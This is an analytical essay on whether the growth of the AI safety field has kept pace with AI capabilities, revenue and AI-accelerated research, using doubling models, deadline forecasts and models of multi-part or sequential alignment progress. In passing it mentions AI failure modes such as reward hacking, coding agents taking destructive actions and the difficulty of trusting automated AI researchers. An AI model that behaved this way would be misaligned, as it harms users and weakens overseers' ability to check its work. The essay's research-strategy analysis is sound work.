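McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the growth of technical safety staff at 21% a year. A reader compared this with figures for capabilities researchers and concluded that the capabilities field was growing by more like 30–40%. At 35% a year, capabilities staff would have grown elevenfold between 2017 and 2025, while safety staff grew 4.6-fold, so capabilities staff would have doubled about 1.3 more times than safety staff.

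If each doubling of safety staff cuts the risk by 5%, the 4.6-fold growth in staff should have cut it by about 11%, assuming the problem has a fixed size. If only relative effort matters, the risk should instead have risen by about 7%. With a 10% cut per doubling, the risk should have fallen by 21% under the first assumption and risen by 14% under the second.

The size of the loss depends on which growth rates are right. The 21% figure is probably too low, because growth from 100 people to 1,100 in eight years is 35% a year, which would mean that safety kept pace.

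| Growth of capabilities staff | Net doublings if safety grew 21% a year | Net doublings if safety grew 35% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| 35% a year | −1.3 | 0 |
| 40% a year | −1.7 | −0.4 |

Even the best case in the table adds less than half a doubling, compared with the 3.5 doublings by which the field grew on the middle count.

The comparison is worse for safety in recent years when AI's growth is measured by revenue. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Revenue doubled 3.9 times over 2024 and 2025, while safety staff, growing by 40% a year, doubled about once. Revenue is not research spending, but it helps pay for the computing power that AI companies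 use in research.

Safety staff are still a small share of the companies' employees. Olson counted 373 among more than 11,000, about one in thirty, although many of the others work in sales or administration and do not make AI more capable.

Alignment might also get harder as AI systems become more capable, regardless of how many people build them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, which means developers need half as much computing power for the same result. It also finds that this improvement has probably outpaced the growth in research effort. At that rate, efficiency would double 16 times in eight years. There is no obvious way to convert a doubling of efficiency into a doubling of safety staff, but comparing headcounts may well understate how much the problem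 has grown.

Headcounts also leave out the AI systems that now do part of the research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

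Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the main reasons for METR's conclusions.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably multiplied researchers' output by much more than two, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from using more computing power to train models, so methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers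 use up the easy ones, which brings her estimate to about ten. She calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about twelve.

A tenfold increase in capabilities labour is 3.3 doublings. If capabilities labour grew that much across the whole industry and safety labour did not grow, safety would lose almost as much ground as it gained in eight years of hiring.

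The increase may be much smaller. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to give them more compute too. Counting this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Making progress 2.5 times as fast through labour alone would take 5.3 times as much labour. If compute grew by the same factor as labour, 2.5 times as much of each would be enough, which is only 1.3 doublings of labour.

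AI also helps safety researchers, as Chen and colleagues showed for failures that have good benchmarks, but it probably doesn't help them as much as it helps capabilities researchers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evaluation is a large part of safety research, and organisations that McAleese classified under it employ 100 of the 604 technical staff in his total. Capabilities research also needs judgement, especially for choosing research directions, but more of it consists of coding and other work that a computer can check.

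The doubling estimates can still hold when capabilities grow. The logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms, so doubling safety effort adds one net doubling whatever happens to capabilities. If it would cut the risk by 5% with capabilities standing still, it would also cut the risk by 5% with capabilities growing quickly, compared with what the risk would otherwise have been. Wiblin's 1% was an estimate of this kind of difference, so growth in capabilities does not refute it. But that growth does undermine the inference that a share of the problem has been solved because the field has doubled 3.5 times.

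Others may doubt that the problem grows at all. In discussing his estimates, McAleese compared AI safety with projects such as the Human Genome Project, which he roughly estimated had about 3,000 researchers, and concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. But the genome stayed the same length while scientists sequenced it, so the comparison works for alignment only if researchers can find methods that keep working as AI improves. Some fixes do carry over to somewhat larger models, but that is weak evidence that the problem has a fixed size.

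### Time for the effort to accumulate

The model in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report includes a deadline. The chance that one more unit of work solves the problem is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total effort people will put in before they need the solution. An earlier deadline makes *x* smaller, which lowers the field's overall chance of success but makes each unit of work done now more valuable.

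Cumulative effort was roughly 300 researcher-years by the end of 2017 and 4,000 by the end of 2025, so the effect is easy to calculate. The table assumes the field stays at 1,100 people after 2025.

| | Deadline at the end of 2027 | Deadline at the end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Total researcher-years | 6,200 | 26,000 |
| Doublings since 2017 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Share solved at 1% per doubling | 4% | 6% |
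| Share solved at 5% per doubling | 20% | 28% |
| Share solved at 10% per doubling | 37% | 49% |

With the earlier deadline, the field's total researcher-years double about two fewer times. The earlier deadline also makes a researcher-year supplied now about 4.2 times as valuable, because it is added to 6,200 others instead of 26,000.

Cotton-Barratt used this reasoning to decide how the field should divide its work. He compared preparing for roughly human-level AI that comes "soon" (by 2035) with preparing for AI that comes "later" (between 2035 and 2085). Most people thought the later dates were much more likely, but he suspected that the field was neglecting the earlier ones.

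His first model assumes that extra work today does not affect how much work other people do:

value of work on soon ÷ value of work on later = *p* × *n* × *r*

Here *p* is the probability that AI comes soon divided by the probability that it comes later. The factor *n* compares how relevant today's work would be in the two cases, which differs because people have a better idea of what will help in the near future. The factor *r* is the total work the problem will receive if AI comes later, divided by the total if it comes soon.

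The second model assumes the opposite, that work attracts more work. If effort grows exponentially, raising the total by 1% leaves it 1% higher at the deadline, whenever that comes. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase always has the same value, so the date doesn't matter. The comparison becomes *p* × *h*, where *h* is the work already done on the later problem divided by the work already done on the sooner one.

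Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates.

| Factor | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, relative probability of soon | 8 | 0.17–1.7 | 0.22 |
| *n*, relative relevance of today's work | 5 | 0.5–3 | 1.5 |
| *r*, relative total work by the deadline | 5 | 1.4–30 | 10 |
| *h*, relative work done so far | 5 | 1–10 | 3 |

With the median values, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work on the early scenarios is about three times as valuable as work on the later ones. The second gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later scenarios is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that the models gave weak support for more attention to the early scenarios.

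The individual estimates behind the medians differ widely. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

Both models now favour work on AI arriving soon, because *p* has risen so much. The second model does so whenever *p* is above a third, which means a more than 25% chance that AI comes in the soon period, assuming it comes in one of the two. The soon period ends in 2035. Someone who now gives it an 80% chance has a *p* of 4. With the other medians unchanged, the first model then favours soon work by a factor of 60 and the second by a factor of 12.

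Some forecasters expect the deadline much earlier than 2035. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its predictions within a week of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their rough definition, a company with such AI would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

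Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned less than a 4% probability to the speedup they now think AI has produced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt was surprised too, having expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

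A deadline at the end of 2027 would leave little time for the field to grow, since hiring at 40% a year adds only about half a doubling annually. The student in Hassan's career calculator would graduate in 2029, too late to contribute. Work by current researchers would be worth more, because the calculator spreads the benefit over 15,000 quality-adjusted researcher-years and the real total might be less than half of that. The same rule therefore favours research today and makes long-term plans to expand the field look much worse.

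Counting researcher-years also assumes that more researchers can make up for less time. Some research has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the result of the one before. If alignment takes ten such steps of a year each, a field of 1,100 people needs ten years, just as a field of 100 does, unless some of the added researchers can finish a step faster. Wiblin pictures insights coming one after another, which suggests that at least part of alignment research is sequential.

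Cotra argues that a tenfold increase in labour from AI at Anthropic is more like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside than replacing each researcher with a team of ten. Ten people do not get ten times as much done per hour as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same acceleration by hiring any number of people.

AI could therefore help with sequential research in a way that adding staff has not. At ten times the speed, ten one-year steps would take one year. But researchers may have to wait for a model to finish training before they can study it, and Forethought notes that training a new generation can take months. If each one-year step consists of nine months of work and three months of waiting, and AI speeds up only the work, a step still takes 3.9 months. Ten steps then take more than three years, which is too long for a deadline in 2027.

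The position may be less bad than this for several reasons. People may not need a complete solution by the time the first superhuman AI researcher exists. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. The automated researchers could also work on alignment during that period, if people can trust and check what they produce.

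Governments and companies can also move the deadline. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. For a staff of 1,100, postponing the deadline from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028 would add 1,100 researcher-years, or about a quarter of a doubling. Doubling the staff for 2027 would add as many, but a pause would also allow another year for steps that must happen in order.

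It no longer looks safe to expect decades of steady growth to make up for a small gain per doubling. But an estimate of 5% per doubling implies the same progress by 2025 whether people need the solution in 2027 or 2045.

### Progress that comes in parts

80,000 Hours' framework measures progress as a percentage of the problem solved, which can suggest that solving 30% of a problem brings 30% of the benefit. Some critics object that many problems yield benefits only when all the parts are in place. Nine-tenths of a space elevator, for example, can't lift anything into orbit. They suggest that alignment could be similar if any remaining flaw in a powerful system's goals might still lead to disaster.

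The critics also argue that diminishing returns hardly matter for such problems. If the solution takes a fixed number of hours, someone has to do both the easy and the difficult work, and every hour is equally necessary. A recruit in 2025 would then contribute as much as a recruit in 2017, whereas under logarithmic returns the later recruit would contribute about an eleventh as much.

Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem already allows for a pay-off that comes only when the problem is solved. Expected returns still diminish in this case because nobody knows in advance how many hours the solution will take.

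The model has a bigger problem when success requires several separate solutions. Suppose alignment has five essential parts whose difficulties are independent, and each part has a 10% chance of being solved in each of the next ten doublings, as in a log-uniform distribution. The chance of solving all five after *n* doublings is then (*n*/10)⁵.

| Doublings | Average share of the parts solved | Chance that all five are solved |
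|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 70% | 17% |
| 9 | 90% | 59% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

After 3.5 doublings, researchers could show real progress on a third of the parts and still have almost no chance of a complete solution. The last doubling adds 41 percentage points to the chance of success, more than the first eight combined. An estimate of 10% per doubling would therefore be far too high for the field's early growth and far too low for its later growth.

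The record since 2017 fits this pattern well. Developers have made several kinds of misbehaviour less common, but scalable oversight and good behaviour in unfamiliar situations remain open problems. If a powerful system is safe only when all of these problems are solved, the improvements so far have reduced the largest risks less than their number suggests.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the parts of alignment are unlikely to be independent. Better oversight would help researchers find reward hacking, for example. In the extreme case where all five parts are equally difficult, researchers solve them together, and each doubling again adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Partial progress also has some value. A coding agent that takes fewer destructive actions is useful now, and a somewhat more trustworthy AI may help with the remaining parts.

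One discovery might also matter more than everything else. Comparing AI safety with other projects, McAleese estimated that the Apollo programme involved about 400,000 people, while the law of universal gravitation took only Isaac Newton. If alignment is more like gravitation, adding researchers helps mainly by making the field more likely to include someone who can make the key discovery.

Returns would not be logarithmic if progress depended on a discovery that few people could make. Suppose each researcher independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being able to make it. A field of 100 people then has about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a field of 1,100 has about a 10% chance. The chance rises almost in proportion to the number of people, so this growth, about 3.5 doublings, adds about nine percentage points. With logarithmic returns of one point per doubling, it would add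 only 3.5.

Growth would have achieved much less if the people most likely to make the discovery were also the most eager to join. They might already have been among the first 100, in which case the next thousand added little. We cannot tell from the field's headcount whether this happened. The number of doublings is therefore a poor guide to progress for anyone who expects a single discovery to decide the matter, even if the percentage per doubling fairly summarizes their uncertainty.

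### Effort that never does harm

A doubling estimate treats the effect of more effort as a positive percentage, which Dickens and Yudkowsky dispute in the comments on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*. Dickens blames safety research for making AI easier to sell and thinks researchers should have done more theoretical work that companies could not turn directly into products.

Training on human feedback is probably the best example for his case. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it accounts for much of the progress on teaching AI systems what people value. It is also one of the reasons for the industry's growth. Forethought lists it among the software advances that made language models far more useful, because it turns a system that imitates internet text into a helpful assistant.

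Worry about AI risk may have had a similar effect before there were any products. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving has repeated a suggestion by the scientist Michael Nielsen that one of the biggest effects of this worry was the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not endorse the suggestion, but thought people concerned about AI had not grappled with it enough.

Yudkowsky warns that useless work is a distraction, and that researchers who exaggerate their results encourage people to seize on any sign of progress. Decision-makers could then feel safe enough to continue when they should stop.

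Hassan suggests a 10% chance of an equal and opposite effect, which would lower the expected reduction per doubling from 5% to 4%. More generally, if the benefit is *s* and there is a probability *h* of an equally large harm instead, the expected reduction is *s* × (1 − 2*h*).

| Chance that a doubling does harm | Expected reduction per doubling | Expected reduction after 3.5 doublings |
|---|---|---|
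| 0% | 5% | 16% |
| 10% | 4% | 13% |
| 30% | 2% | 7% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

The 30% row corresponds to an assumption that another commenter quoted from a model by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The model's defaults for a small project on AI misalignment are a 96.4% chance of no effect and a 70% chance that any effect it does have is good. The commenter concluded that anyone averse to risk should prioritise finding out whether their work helps or harms.

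A small chance of harm can outweigh a likely benefit if the harm is large enough. If a result has a 90% chance of doing good and a 10% chance of doing harm, the harm would have to be nine times as large as the benefit to cancel it. A technique that helped start a race between AI companies could do far more damage than an ordinary research result does good.

One reply is that deducting another fifth for harm might count it twice, because a well-made estimate already includes the possibility of harm. Wiblin gave the reduction in risk he expected from doubling effort, but he did not explain how he reached the figure, so there is no way to tell whether he allowed for harm. Another reply is that AI companies had strong commercial reasons to make their systems follow instructions, and would probably have found similar techniques without help from safety researchers. This weakens the case that safety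 research did harm, but it also reduces the credit that safety research deserves for the improvement.

The doubling rule makes acceleration look fairly harmless. If safety research brought the deadline forward from the end of 2028 to the end of 2027, a field of 1,100 people would lose about a quarter of a doubling. At 5% per doubling, that is about 1.2% of the remaining risk, while the 3.5 doublings of growth would have removed 16%. On these figures, safety research would have to bring the deadline forward by many years before the lost research time outweighed the gain.

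That result assumes that time matters only as a source of researcher-years. If important steps have to happen in sequence, or if governments need the time to prepare, losing a year is much worse than losing a quarter of a doubling. Dickens advises people considering a career in AI safety to work out first why safety work has been harmful in the past and how they would avoid repeating that harm. He considers this more important than adjusting the inputs to a cost-effectiveness model.
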